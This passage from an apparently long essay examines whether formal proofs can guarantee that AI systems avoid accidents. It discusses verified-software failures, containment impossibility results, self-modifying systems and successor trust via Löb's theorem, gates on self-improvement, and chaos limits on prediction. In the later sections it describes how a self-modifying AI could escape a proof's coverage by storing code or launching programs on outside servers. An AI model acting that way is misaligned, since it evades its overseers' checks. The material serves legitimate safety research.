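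A small example shows what such a proof contains. A pump fills a tank that can safely hold 10 bar of pressure. Once a second, a controller reads a gauge and runs the pump for the next second only if the gauge reads 9.6 bar or less. The pump adds at most 0.2 bar in a second, and the gauge is wrong by at most 0.1 bar.

The theorem is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. It starts at or below 10, so it is enough to show that if the pressure is at or below 10 at the start of any second, it stays at or below 10 until the next second begins. There are two cases.

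- If the gauge reads 9.6 or less, the true pressure is at most 9.7. The pump adds at most 0.2, so the pressure ends no higher than 9.9.
- If the gauge reads more than 9.6, the pump stays off. The pressure doesn't rise, so it is still at most 10.

That covers every second forever, and no run of bad luck can get around it as long as the following assumptions hold:

1. The pressure starts at or below 10 bar.
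2. The pump never adds more than 0.2 bar in a second.
3. Nothing else raises the pressure, such as a fire next to the tank or a chemical reaction inside it.
4. The pump stops the moment the controller turns it off.
5. The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar, and it shows the current pressure of the whole tank.
6. The controller never misses a second.

Anyone who relies on the theorem for a real tank needs three more:

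7. The program in the controller really follows the rule, which means that the compiler, the processor and the rounding of numbers are all in order.
8. The proof checker accepts only valid proofs.
9. This particular tank can still hold 10 bar after years of corrosion.

Suppose a worn pump keeps running for two seconds after the controller switches it off. The pressure can be 9.9 bar at switch-off, so it can reach 10.3 bar before the pump stops. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this pump because it was proved for one that stops sooner.

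If all nine assumptions hold, the pressure stays within its limit, so the chance of exceeding it is at most the sum of the chances that each assumption fails. If each has at most a one in 100,000 chance of failing during the tank's lifetime, the total risk is at most nine in 100,000. This bound holds even if several assumptions fail together from a shared cause, whereas majority voting among redundant parts loses most of its value when that happens. But the one in 100,000 figure has to come from experience with pumps and gauges, not the proof. Any assumption that nobody noticed adds risk that the sum leaves out.

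### What has gone wrong in verified software

Formal verification is machine-checked proof that a model of a system meets its specification. It has been used long enough to show where failures still occur. The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to memory and hardware). Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that they had proved its C code correct. The proof took 20 person-years, including work on tools, and ran to about 200,000 lines, or roughly 23 for each of the kernel's 8,700 or so lines of C.

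The original proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and a small amount of hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work checked the compiled program directly, so users no longer had to trust the compiler. Further proofs can therefore replace some assumptions.

CompCert is a C compiler whose central parts have been proved to preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues tested it and other compilers by generating random C programs, running each through several compilers and looking for disagreements. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tried sometimes produced wrong code without warning. The bugs in CompCert were in its unproved parts, and they found no wrong-code errors in the version then under development after about six years of processor time.

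One kind of CompCert bug is a small version of the pump problem. The compiler sometimes wrote a number too large for the space in a processor instruction, because its formal model of the processor left out the size limit. In that case the assembler, the next tool in the chain, caught the mistake.

Fonseca and colleagues did a similar study of distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), they examined three verified systems and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the protocols. Some crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

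These studies support both sides. As Tegmark and Omohundro would hope, the proofs eliminated failures in the parts they covered, including those that programmers find hardest. But "verified" systems still failed because of the assumptions surrounding the proofs. Nearly all the evidence is also about software, where a complete description of the object being verified exists.

Engineers have verified smaller pieces of systems that are closer to the physical world. A participant in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* cites chip designers who proved that a circuit divides numbers correctly, with a proof that took 7.5 hours to run. The participant notes that these designers still rely on simulation and random tests for whole chips. Another participant cites a 2015 verification of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots how to avoid a mid-air collision. A third says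 the proof covered only part of the problem and assumed that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical trouble.

### AI that writes the proofs

At twenty person-years for one kernel, proof is far too slow for a plan to rebuild the world's infrastructure, so the plan needs AI to do most of the work. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that AI had gone from proving 56.5% of Metamath theorems in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022. In 2025, the company Harmonic reported that its AI had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

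Verified programs matter more for preventing accidents than olympiad problems do. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues, presents 12,504 formal specifications for testing whether AI can write a program and prove that it meets its specification. Off-the-shelf language models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language that automates much of the proving, on 44% in the Rust-based Verus, and on 27% in Lean. On an older Dafny test, where the program is supplied and the model only has to help with the proof, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year.

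AI has improved quickly since then, so these figures are best read as a minimum. Most of the tasks are also about the size of a programming exercise, and a kernel is much harder. Omohundro argues that the gap should close. He says that a competent programmer already has a reason to believe their code works, and that a formal proof tends to be only four to ten times as long as an informal one. The history of bugs suggests that many programmers' reasons are flawed, but provers are designed to find those flaws.

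So AI seems able to write the proofs, perhaps well before superintelligence. But every task in the benchmark provides a specification, and none requires the AI to check whether that specification describes a safe tank.

### Dickson's five limitations

Andrew Dickson's 2024 paper *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes the fullest case against expecting strong guarantees about the physical world any time soon. His main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the onboard software would not fail because of its own bugs. The proofs did not cover the landing itself or a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for a fifth of that risk, so perfect software would have cut the chance of failure from about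 50% to 40%.

Dickson lists five limitations, and Omohundro answered in the discussion below the essay.

Proofs are about symbols, so a guarantee about a physical system is at best a guarantee about a rough approximation of it, for a short time. Omohundro answered that people have built millions of bridges from engineers' equations and safety rules, and many have stood for centuries. Designers could write those rules in Lean and prove that a new bridge follows them. Another participant objected that he could easily design a bridge to fall down while obeying every rule. Omohundro accepted that present rules won't stop a hostile designer and said that people need stricter ones.

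**The worst dangers are too complex to model.** Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus inside a human body for years. In 2022, researchers simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Omohundro replies that the simulation is unnecessary, because the proof only has to show that the synthesiser makes nothing without a valid signature, and a committee decides what to sign. This is a good answer to misuse but a weaker one to accidents. If the committee signed a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine would make it and the proof would still hold.

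A proof may need far less data than a simulation does, which helps answer the objection that nobody can collect the data. Even a perfect model needs the starting state of the world as input, and a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. But the proof for the tank uses a single fact about the starting state, that the pressure is at most 10 bar, and does not need the position of any molecule. When no such shortcut exists, Omohundro would keep people away from the system until somebody can show it is safe.

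Dickson expects AI to speed up proving, but to solve the modelling problems only once it is superintelligent, which would be too late. Omohundro points to rapid progress in automated proving, but this addresses the concern about proofs more than the one about models.

**Nobody can tell whether the proof applies to the machine.** Even if a synthesiser comes with a valid proof, a buyer would still have to know that its wires and transistors match the design, with no defects or hidden additions. Omohundro proposes tamper sensors and a verifiable history of each part from the factory onwards, but the factory and the sensors then need guarantees too.

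*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* treats some objections like these as misunderstandings of the proposal and others as disagreements about facts. One misunderstanding concerns the failure rate. A participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay complained that Dickson had accused his opponents of promising a rate of zero, when Dalrymple's group asks only for a proven upper limit on the probability of failure. Safeguarded AI, the programme Dalrymple set up at ARIA, a British government research funder, also requires only such a limit. Dickson replied that Tegmark and Omohundro do write in absolute terms, and that against a clever adversary anything much less than certainty won't be enough.

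Even Omohundro, the proof position's main advocate, conceded that proof can't rule out every failure of physical parts. He was discussing how anyone could prove that a ship won't lose power, as the container ship did that brought down the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore in 2024. A circuit diagram leaves out power supply failures, and a calculation at the level of atoms is hopeless. Omohundro answered that in general people can't prevent physical failures, but they can put accurate limits on their probability and on the damage. For systems with moving parts, he is therefore promising only that accidents will be rare.

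### A worked case: cars that don't cause crashes

David Manheim's *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* shows how this more modest version could work. He starts with a verified kernel, so that certain software crashes can't happen, then adds measured failure rates for the sensors and a formal definition of safe driving. A neural network can do the driving, but a small verified program blocks any action that would violate the definition.

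The definition comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules from the company Mobileye. One rule sets the minimum gap to the car in front:

gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the rear car, u the speed of the front car and ρ the rear car's reaction time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. Suppose both cars are doing 30 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The required gap is then about 83 metres, and it can be proved that a rear car keeping that distance won't hit the one in front. If worn brakes reduce b to 3, the car needs about 125 metres, so a gap of 83 may not be enough.

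Manheim claims that such a car wouldn't *cause* crashes, except through sensor failures, which would occur at a small and calculable rate. It could still be in a crash if it met a reckless driver or a pedestrian who jumped into the road. This distinction fits the definition of a technical accident quite well, since a car that a drunk driver hits has usually worked just as its designers believed it would. Omohundro welcomed the proposal but wanted more levels of analysis, because someone could, for example, take over many individually well-behaved cars and use them to block a city's roads.

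Another participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay described a requirement that is much harder to write down. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other. But proving that the program never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database by sending it a series of normal requests would require a model of every system the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found. Omohundro's plan implies that people should verify the databases too, and the requirement has no proof until they do.

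### What more intelligence would change

A superintelligent system would remove the objection about labour, and people probably wouldn't have to trust it, since a simple program can check its proofs. It could also avoid much of the complexity, because a good enough engineer can often replace a machine that is hard to model with one that is easy to model, as designers of verified software already do. Nobody can redesign the human immune system or the weather this way, so proofs about them would still need models of things no engineer designed.

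Dickson's point about timing also changes, because asking what a superintelligent system could do assumes that the help arrives. But the designers want a guarantee about the system before they switch it on, when they have only weaker AI to help them. They can safely accept a theorem from an untrusted system because a 300-line program can check the proof. A world model is harder to accept, because no such program can check whether it is true.

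Greater intelligence doesn't remove the objection that a proof relies on assumptions about the physical world, such as that pumps stop on command, which can only be checked by observation. Omohundro says much the same about physics. Some of its basic assumptions have enormous experimental support but no proof, and he would add them as axioms while watching for an adversary who can break them. His example is Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips in which a program reads certain cells over and over to flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to access. A proof about the program's logic doesn't cover this, because the fault is in the electronics. A superintelligent system would find many more such effects than people have and could include them in better models, but it would have no proof that it had found them all.

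Intelligence can even make an error in the model more dangerous. Suppose someone asks a very capable system to fill the tank as fast as possible, subject to a proof that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. It will find that the controller can run the pump up to a reading of 9.7 instead of 9.6. The proof still works, because 9.7 plus 0.1 for the gauge and 0.2 for the pump is exactly 10. Under the old rule, the gauge could be wrong by twice the 0.1 bar its makers promised without causing an accident, but now any error beyond 0.1 bar can push the tank over its limit. The checker accepts both proofs, so designers who want to keep the margin have to put it in the specification.

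## The case that logic and computability forbid a general guarantee

The proof about the tank covered one controller, which its designer had kept simple enough to prove things about. A superintelligent system would have to deal with many programs, including its own and those of strangers. No single method can take any program and correctly report whether running it will cause harm. A superintelligent system can't get around this, because the result covers every algorithm, including the one it runs on. The dispute is over whether preventing accidents requires such a method.

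### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever. A program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will finish only if there is one. Anyone who could tell whether it halts could therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742. The halting problem is to work out, from a program's text and its input, whether it will ever finish. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The proof takes three steps:

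1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, and always reports correctly whether that program halts on that input.
2. Use H to write another program, D. When D receives the text of a program P, it runs H to find out whether P halts with its own text as input. If H reports that P halts, D goes into an endless loop. If H reports that P runs forever, D stops.
3. Now run D on its own text. If H reports that D halts, D loops forever. If H reports that D runs forever, D stops.

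H is wrong about D in both cases, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call the halting problem undecidable, which means that no single algorithm answers it correctly in every case. People can still work out the answer for many individual programs.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as accepting exactly one password. No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. To see why, suppose someone wants to know whether a program Q halts. They write a new program that first runs Q and then, if Q finishes, accepts exactly one password. The new program has the property exactly when Q halts, so a perfect test for the property would solve the halting problem.

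Both theorems are about computers with unlimited memory. On a real computer, a program that never halts must eventually repeat an earlier state, but there are usually far too many states for anyone to use this fact.

### From halting to harm

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applied the same technique to harm. The argument got a lot of press attention when a journal published a version of the paper in 2021.

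Alfonseca and his co-authors assume, in the designers' favour, that somebody has already defined perfectly, in code, what counts as harming people. The designers then want a function Harm(R, D) that reports whether running program R on input D would harm anyone. To show that no such function can exist, the paper describes a program called HaltHarm, which runs any program T on an input I in isolation, where T can't affect anything outside the computer. If T finishes, HaltHarm then runs a routine that definitely harms people. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T halts, so a function that could always recognise harm would solve the halting problem.

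So far the argument applies Rice's theorem to the property "harms people". Alfonseca and colleagues extend it to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate any other program, that its input may be as complex as the state of the world, and that at least one of its available operations harms people. They conclude that nobody can compute a solution to the containment problem, which they define as stopping a machine when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it to act otherwise.

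The words "allowing it to act otherwise" matter because a controller that blocks every program prevents all the harm those programs could do. So does one that runs only programs it can prove harmless, though it will block some harmless ones too. The theorem rules out a controller that always reaches a verdict and never allows a harmful program or blocks a harmless one. But these two errors are very different for preventing accidents, since blocking a harmless program usually makes the system less useful but not less safe.

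After the proof, the 2021 version adds the concession that in the best case people must accept "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" in judging whether a machine is harmful. The engineering position is only that the error rate can be made arbitrarily small. A checker that is allowed to refuse could do even better, because all of its errors could be refusals.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use busy beavers to argue that the problem is hard in practice. A busy beaver is a halting program that writes the most symbols possible for its size. The best one known with five internal states writes 4,098 symbols and takes 47,176,870 steps. When the article came out, nobody had shown whether about 40 other five-state machines ever halt. The record six-state machine took more than 10^36,534 steps. They reason that predicting whether a superintelligent machine is harmful should be harder still,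 since it would have vastly more states.

Size is a poor guide to this kind of difficulty, though. A payroll program has far more states than a busy beaver but is much easier to predict, because busy beavers come from a search for the most extreme programs of each size. The five-state case has also been settled since 2024, when an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved every remaining machine with a machine-checked proof and confirmed the existing record.

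### One program instead of every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge replied within weeks with *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which points out that the theorem is about arbitrary programs, whereas engineers care about particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is entirely predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

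Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this. They accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and inputs, such as train scheduling, but they think a system that can help with epidemics or climate change can't be restricted this way. CSER answers that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary subroutines, and that solving real problems doesn't seem to require running them. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for the calculations they choose to do.

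A program that prints one sentence is a weak test because it doesn't respond to the world. The following program controls an insulin pump and takes advice from a planner, which can be any program, including one much smarter than the people who wrote the controller.

```
repeat 24 times, once an hour:
    run the planner for at most one minute
    if the planner has produced a number, let dose = that number
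    otherwise, let dose = 0
    if dose is less than 0, let dose = 0
    if dose is more than 2, let dose = 2
    deliver dose units of insulin
```

This program always halts, because it runs the loop 24 times and each round takes a limited time. It never delivers more than 2 units in an hour or 48 in a day, because the last two checks leave the dose between 0 and 2 and nothing changes it before delivery. Nobody needs to know what the planner does or whether it would halt by itself, since the controller cuts it off after a minute.

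The proof assumes that the planner can affect the pump only through the number it produces, and whether that is true depends on the hardware. The proof also doesn't show that the program harms nobody. If the planner always answers 0, the patient gets no insulin, and 2 units might be too much for someone who hasn't eaten. To rule out these harms, the designers would need to know more about the planner and the patient. So CSER is right that the theorem doesn't make safe programs impossible, but the properties that are easy to prove may fall well short of what people want. CSER also warns that complex programs may still be unpredictable in practice.

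The theorem still limits a system that runs or writes arbitrary code. If the system runs only programs it can prove harmless, it will have to reject some harmless ones, however intelligent it is. This limit may matter little when the system writes the code itself, because it can write each program with a proof in mind. For instance, if a task never takes more than a known number of steps, the system can add a counter that stops the program after that many steps, which makes it easy to prove that the program halts.

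The drawbacks are greater for code from elsewhere, such as a bank's decades-old software. The system can rewrite it, confine it as the controller confines the planner, or refuse to run it. The theorem does rule out a service that runs any submitted program with full access to the outside world and stops all the harmful ones without ever refusing a harmless one.

### Every verifier needs a verifier

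Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a broader argument that would apply even to a single program. In *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016), he argues that people can trust a proof only as far as they trust whatever checked it. If a program checked it, something else has to check that program, and so on. The chain usually ends with a human being, whose reasoning nobody can verify. More checking raises the probability that a proof is correct but never brings it to 100%.

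One way to stop the regress is self-verification, in which a program proves that it is correct. Yampolskiy objects that a faulty self-verifier might contain an error that makes it report that it has no errors. Gödel's incompleteness theorem also limits what a consistent proof system can prove about itself.

Yampolskiy is right that absolute certainty is impossible, but this is true of everything people know, including arithmetic. He says his own argument is "certainly not guaranteed to be correct, but probably is". The regress also limits only how sure people can be that a system is safe, since a checker without bugs rejects every invalid proof even if nobody has verified the checker. It doesn't rule out a justified bound on the probability of an accident, and Yampolskiy expects probabilistic methods to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

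People can also run several checkers on the same proof instead of using one checker to verify another. If ten teams write small checkers in different programming languages and run them on different chips, an invalid proof will be accepted only if all ten checkers miss the error. The teams might share a misunderstanding, as Knight and Leveson's students did, but that is less likely with a few hundred lines of code that apply fixed rules than with a missile-defence program.

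The regress also doesn't show why superintelligence should be a special case. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) accepts that people can verify a fixed program that plays tic-tac-toe and calls it "in every sense fully controllable, explainable and safe", even though whatever verifies that program also needs a verifier. If tic-tac-toe is safe enough despite the regress, the case against superintelligence has to rest on something else. For Yampolskiy, this is mainly that a superintelligent system would keep changing itself.

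### The perpetual safety machine

In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*), Yampolskiy compared controlling superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine", which he thinks is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks the argument into premises. AI systems will keep learning, eventually rewrite themselves, and meet people who want to misuse them. An existential disaster leaves no second chance. Safety therefore requires the most complex software ever written to have no bugs at the start and still have none a hundred years later, which no complex software has ever achieved. Formal verification can approach certainty but not reach it, and a self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, where a proof about the system doesn't cover them.

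The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. A perpetual motion machine would violate the laws of thermodynamics, but no known law requires safety to decline over time. Error-correcting codes can already preserve a program as long as something supplies power and replaces worn parts.

Safety also doesn't require zero bugs. Many bugs do no serious harm, and by the earlier lifetime arithmetic, the total risk can stay small over endless rewrites if the risk of each one falls fast enough. But the required rate of decline is demanding. If the first rewrite has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster and the nth has that chance divided by n², the total stays below 1.65 in a million, but the thousandth rewrite must have only a one-in-a-trillion chance.

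In the preprint *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, Scrivens (2026) asks whether any check could meet such a schedule and still let the system improve. At each step the system proposes a change to itself, and a gate accepts or rejects it. The gate accepts the nth change with probability δₙ if the change is unsafe and tₙ if it is safe. For endless improvement at limited risk, the δₙ must add up to a finite number while the tₙ add up to infinity.

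Scrivens shows that one common kind of gate usually fails. A classifier judges each change by features that safe and unsafe changes can share, as a spam filter does with email. Making it stricter about unsafe changes also makes it reject more safe ones, according to the bound

tₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β,

where C is a constant and β is less than 1. If δₙ shrinks like 1/n⁴ and β is one half, for example, tₙ can't shrink more slowly than 1/n². The ts then have a finite sum, and the system eventually stops accepting improvements. In an example with a million steps and an allowance of at most one unsafe acceptance on average, the best classifier accepts about 87 safe changes, while a gate that demands proof accepts about 500,000. There are exceptions, because a classifier may satisfy both conditions if δₙ shrinks slowly enough while still having a finite sum.

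A gate that accepts only changes proven safe can avoid the limit, since it can accept some safe changes and no unsafe ones. This is a good answer to the claim that perpetual safety is impossible in principle. But the answer holds by definition, because Scrivens calls a verifier sound only if every change it accepts is safe. In practice, the proof could rest on a false assumption about the world.

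Scrivens also tested a simple gate of this kind on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The gate accepts only changes too small to carry the model past a safety margin. It let through about 35% of safe changes, but its zero error rate depended on an estimate of how quickly the model's behaviour varies with its parameters. The theory also counts accepted changes without measuring how much they improve the system, so a long series of tiny changes could satisfy it.

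These answers address Yampolskiy's analogy better than his point about code stored outside the system. Suppose a system stores instructions for itself on a public server, and someone alters them before it reads them back. Its designers can require it to treat whatever it reads as untrusted, as the pump controller treats its planner. But if the system starts another program on that server, a proof about the original system doesn't cover the new program.

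The argument is also mainly about whether people can keep control. A commenter on *Designing for perpetual control*, an essay about the same comparison, separates this from the question of whether a community of AI systems can control itself. The commenter thinks people couldn't control much more intelligent systems for long. But humanity is also a "perpetual learning machine" and has to avoid disaster without anyone more intelligent to supervise it, so an argument that no such machine can stay safe would also apply to people.

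### Trusting a successor

A system that rewrites itself faces the problem of verifying itself from the inside. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that a real agent is part of the world it reasons about, so its model of the world has to fit inside that world and it has to reason about itself as another physical thing.

Before switching to a new version, such a system might require proof that the new version is safe. It usually can't work out every future action of the new version in advance; if it could, it would have little need for a more capable version. It therefore needs a general argument: the new version acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, whatever the new version proves is true, and so its actions will be safe. The problem is the second step, the claim that whatever the new version proves is true.

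In 1955, the logician Martin Löb published a theorem that limits when a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. If any system strong enough to do basic arithmetic can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true", it can also prove P. For example, a system without contradictions can't prove 0 = 1, so it also can't prove "if this system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1 is true".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, drew out what this means for a self-modifying system. They were looking for agents that "tile", meaning that each one approves of building another very similar to itself. The obstacle arises as follows:

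1. The old version does something only if it can prove, in a proof system T, that doing so is safe.
2. The new version follows the same rule and also uses T.
3. The old version can prove that every action of the new version will come with a proof in T that the action is safe.
4. To conclude that those actions really will be safe, it needs to know that whatever T proves safe is safe.
5. By Löb's theorem, T can establish this only for actions that it can already prove safe one at a time.

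So the old version can't approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, but it could approve one that reasons more weakly. If the old version uses T plus an axiom that T is reliable, it can approve a new version that uses T alone. The next version would then have to use something weaker than T. A system that starts with a hundred such axioms, one on top of another, runs out of them after a hundred rewrites.

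The old version can't prove its successor safe in this way, but the successor may still be safe. A commenter on *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI paper* suggests a simple solution, which is to let every version act only on proofs in T and build only versions with the same restriction. The old version can check a new version's code for this restriction without proving that T is reliable. People who trust T for their own reasons can then trust the whole series.

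The commenter asks whether a fixed set of axioms, T, is too limiting, since no version of the system could ever improve on it. For designers who mainly want to avoid accidents, the limitation looks quite small, because nearly all ordinary mathematics fits within axioms that mathematicians settled on about a century ago.

Another approach is to give up certainty and reason with probabilities. Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. The algorithm treats each statement as a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true, and the share's price is the statement's probability. It sets prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits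 while risking only a limited amount.

An algorithm of this kind comes to treat its own future judgement as reliable. Given that its later price for a statement will be above 70 cents, it sets its present price at roughly 70 cents or more. But this holds only in the long run, and the theory gives no useful limit on how long the errors take to become small. A system about to replace itself would need a measure of how reliable its judgement is now.

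Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, extend the probabilistic approach. They consider an agent that chooses a complete plan, with an action for every situation it might meet, to get the best expected result by its own standards. If results depend only on how the agent behaves, it has no reason to prefer a plan that involves rewriting itself, because it could have chosen a plan with the same behaviour from the start.

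No realistic agent, however, can choose all its future actions at once. For an agent that chooses them one at a time, a similar proof must assume that each action in a good plan also looks good by itself. The paper calls this result unsatisfying because the agent trusts itself only through a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that its own decisions are good. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches, far from practical advice. The results are also about whether an agent would *want* to change itself. An agent with a harmful goal could pass that test, and an agent with a good goal could still make a mistake while editing its code.

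### Safe, trusted and generally intelligent

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, use similar self-reference to prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at the same time. Taken at face value, this would be very bad news for anyone hoping that a superintelligent system could prevent accidents. A great deal depends on the definitions:

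- An AI system takes a problem and either gives an answer or abstains, for example by answering "don't know".
- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. On every problem it either answers correctly or abstains.
- *Trust* is the assumption that the system is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if, for every problem to which a human has a provably correct solution, the system also has some chance above zero of solving it.

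In the simplest version of the proof, a system A must say whether programs always halt, and it always answers or abstains within finite time. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that runs A on the program's own text. If A answers that the program always halts, the program loops forever. Otherwise it stops at once. If A is safe, it can't answer that the program always halts, because giving that answer would make it false. The program therefore halts, and anyone who assumes that A is safe can prove this in a few lines. People can thus solve a problem that A can't, so A isn't an AGI.

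The proof is valid, but "safe" here refers to whether statements are true or false, not whether harm occurs. A system that answers "don't know" to a trick question hasn't caused an accident. If the question was whether to run an unfamiliar program, the system can leave it unrun. Abstaining is dangerous only when there is no safe way to stop, as with the ventilator.

The definition of AGI is even more demanding, because a single unsolved problem disqualifies a system. People have blind spots of the same kind. For example, Alice can't correctly answer yes or no to the question "Will Alice answer no to this question?", but if she stays silent, anyone else can correctly answer no. Few people would conclude that Alice lacks general intelligence. A superintelligent system has to excel at only *nearly* all intellectual work, so it can also fail on such puzzles and still qualify.

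Trust matters because the human proof assumes that A is safe. If A acted on the same assumption about itself, it would answer that the program halts, which would make the program loop and the answer false. This resembles the limit that Löb's theorem puts on a system proving its own soundness. A second system that trusts A could solve the puzzle built for A, but Panigrahy and Sharan can build a new puzzle for any improved version of A, or for the two systems combined.

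The result holds even if the system's answers may be imprecise. Panigrahy and Sharan also consider a system that states probabilities and counts as safe if each is within 25 percentage points of the true value. For any such system that always finishes its work, there is a program that can be proved to halt with a probability of at least 99%, but on which the system always abstains.

The argument doesn't depend on unlimited memory either. For any time limit, one can construct a program that provably doesn't halt within the limit if the system is safe, though the system itself would need nearly the whole limit to output that answer.

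Every version of the argument requires a problem that refers back to the system solving it. Panigrahy and Sharan suggest that such problems may not be far-fetched for general-purpose systems, because many other programs might call on these systems. In a chemical plant, for instance, a safety system might have to predict whether a valve will open while the valve's controller reads the prediction and does the opposite. The system could not publish a correct prediction, however intelligent it was, but an engineer could disconnect the controller from the prediction.

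## The case that the physical world cannot be predicted well enough

The valve in the chemical plant was unpredictable only because its controller could read the prediction. Other physical systems are hard to predict even though nothing in them reacts to a forecast. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so two states that no instrument can tell apart soon lead to very different results. Since no measurement is perfect, forecasts of such a system eventually become worthless, even for someone who knows the laws exactly and has unlimited computing power. More intelligence won't help much if preventing an accident depends on such a forecast.

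### Twelve bounces

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through an example that is small enough to check by hand. (The research organisation AI Impacts published it alongside his essay with Johnson.) Three round disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and a ball bounces between them without losing speed. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm. An error in the ball's path grows like this:

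1. The ball reaches a disk a tiny distance d to one side of its expected path.
2. Because the disk is round, the surface there faces a slightly different way, by an angle of at least d/R.
3. Turning a mirror by some angle turns the reflection by twice that angle, so the ball leaves the disk at least 2d/R off course.
4. By the time it has crossed the gap to the next disk, it is at least 2Ld/R from where it should be.

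With these measurements 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five. Suppose somebody launches the ball with an error no wider than an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres.

| Bounces | Error in the ball's position |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000001 mm |
| 4 | 0.00006 mm |
| 8 | 0.04 mm |
| 10 | 1 mm |
| 12 | 24 mm |

After 12 bounces the error is larger than the radius of a disk, so a ball predicted to hit the centre may miss the disk completely. Predicting each further bounce requires five times the precision at launch. A machine that places the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. A machine a million times more precise, which places the ball to within the width of an atom, can predict only eight or nine more.

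Heninger treats the width of an atom as a limit in principle on precision, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, under which a more exact position means a less exact velocity. This limit seems too strict, because a real pinball weighs about 80 grams, and the principle allows much finer aim for such a heavy object. A rough calculation puts the quantum limit at about 20 bounces. That is still a small number, and no amount of thinking will raise it, so the correction makes little difference to the argument.

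Heninger and Johnson conclude that even an arbitrarily intelligent predictor could not reliably predict a chaotic system more than a short time ahead. Instruments, rounding in the calculation, outside disturbances, heat and quantum effects all add uncertainty, and nobody can remove all of it. The predictor could often still predict statistics, such as how often the ball in a pinball game leaves by the left side, but in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably.

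### Steering instead of forecasting

Good pinball players keep the ball away from the chaotic parts of the board rather than predict 12 bounces. Heninger himself says that professionals catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores points and brings it back. He takes this as a sign that chaos limits their skill. His critics in online discussions take it as a refutation, because players who can't predict the ball still control the game. One claims that professionals can keep a ball in play for days.

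The critics argue that predicting a system and controlling it are different problems. An engineer can keep a system out of its chaotic states, damp its motion so that errors shrink, or steer it with frequent small corrections. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if left alone, but fast controllers that are not especially sophisticated hold it in place. A pendulum will balance upside down if its pivot vibrates fast enough.

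The pinball example shows how much steering can achieve. Suppose a camera and a magnet re-aim the ball before every bounce, to within a tenth of a millimetre. The error grows to about half a millimetre by the next disk, and the magnet corrects it. This can go on indefinitely, even though the initial aiming error is a million times the width of an atom, because the controller never has to predict more than one bounce ahead.

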